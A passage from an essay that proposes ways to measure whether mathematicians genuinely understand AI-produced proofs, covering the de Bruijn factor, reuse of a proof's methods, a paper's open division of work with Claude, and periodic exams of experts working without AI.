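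A related measure is the de Bruijn factor, which the blog Computational Complexity (2026) defines as the length of the formal proof divided by the length of the human one. A high factor may mean either that experts share enough background to follow a short proof, or that the human proof leaves out steps that nobody could supply.

Researchers could give an expert a short account of the proof, choose some of the omitted steps at random, and ask the expert to fill them in without AI. Lean could check the answers once somebody had translated them into Lean. Rubinstein's outline of the shortened proof, for example, is 45 pages long. If experts can restore most of the missing steps from it, then it contains most of what people need to know.

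### New theorems from old ideas

When mathematicians understand a method, they usually apply it to other problems. McBurnett reports that within ten days the company Axiom had extended Alpöge's method to a version of the Riemann hypothesis for families of number fields, which are extensions of the ordinary fractions. The extension still depends on three published theorems. It is good evidence that the method works beyond its first use, but weaker evidence that people understand it, because AI systems can also extend a method.

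*Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026) is unusually open about how its author and Claude divided the work. It builds on one of OpenAI's manuscripts to study number systems in which factorisation into primes may not be unique. The author chose the problem, decided to make a constant in OpenAI's argument explicit, and worked through the proofs. Claude worked out the explicit form of the argument and wrote the new Lean files and most of the text. A citation database would record a mathematician reusing an AI's idea, although Claude did much of the reusing. The author may well understand the argument, having worked through it, but the existence of the new theorem doesn't show that.

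Searching for reusable ideas can also be partly automated. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) searches OpenAI's October manuscripts for new techniques that mathematicians could apply elsewhere, using Claude for the first round of extraction and for a preliminary judgment of what was new. The resulting list is a useful place to start learning, but mathematicians still have to understand the techniques on it.

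Counting new theorems also mixes up uses of a result with uses of its proof. A mathematician can write "by the Riemann hypothesis" without knowing the proof, but has to know what a step of the proof does to adapt it to a different problem. Counts should include only adaptations of the proof, and papers should state what the AI contributed, as the paper on quadratic fields does. Reuse in a distant field would be especially convincing evidence of understanding if the people involved could explain, without AI, why the idea works there.

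A later proof that takes a different route, like the one that followed the August result on zeros, can also be a sign of understanding. Mathematicians can compare the two proofs to see which ideas both need. But if another AI found the second proof, the field may now have two proofs to understand.

### Experts who can find the breaking point

The most demanding sign of understanding is that experts can say what would happen to the argument if its assumptions changed. The volunteers who examined Masullo's draft did something like this when they traced the whole claim to one step. But they worked with coding agents, so testing their own understanding would require asking them about a different flaw without the agents.

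Experts can prepare for famous questions. Once a few expositions explain why Alpöge's proof fails for the Davenport–Heilbronn function, anybody can repeat the explanation, so examiners will need less familiar functions. For questions about structure, they could alter the code in a new place each time. This allows a practically unlimited number of questions, but many will be about trivial details, so somebody with good judgment has to pick the ones that matter.

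Perhaps no single person will ever be able to answer questions about every part of a proof that draws on 50 years of number theory. Keil's research on relying on other people's knowledge suggests that science often works this way. A field could still measure its coverage by dividing the proof into its main parts and finding the share that at least three people outside the company can explain and defend without AI. If the proof has 20 main parts and 14 of them meet this standard, coverage is 70%. The standard requires three people so that the field doesn't lose its understanding of a part when one person retires.

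Even with full coverage, twenty small groups could each understand one part of the proof while nobody could explain how the parts together show that the zeros lie on the line. The exam would therefore also need some questions about the whole proof, including the one about the Davenport–Heilbronn function, for people who claim to understand its overall plan.

The field could repeat the exam after one year and after five, with new questions of the same kind, to see whether understanding is spreading or whether mathematicians have moved on to the next AI proof. Each round might take a few dozen number theorists an afternoon, probably far less work than refereeing Masullo's draft.
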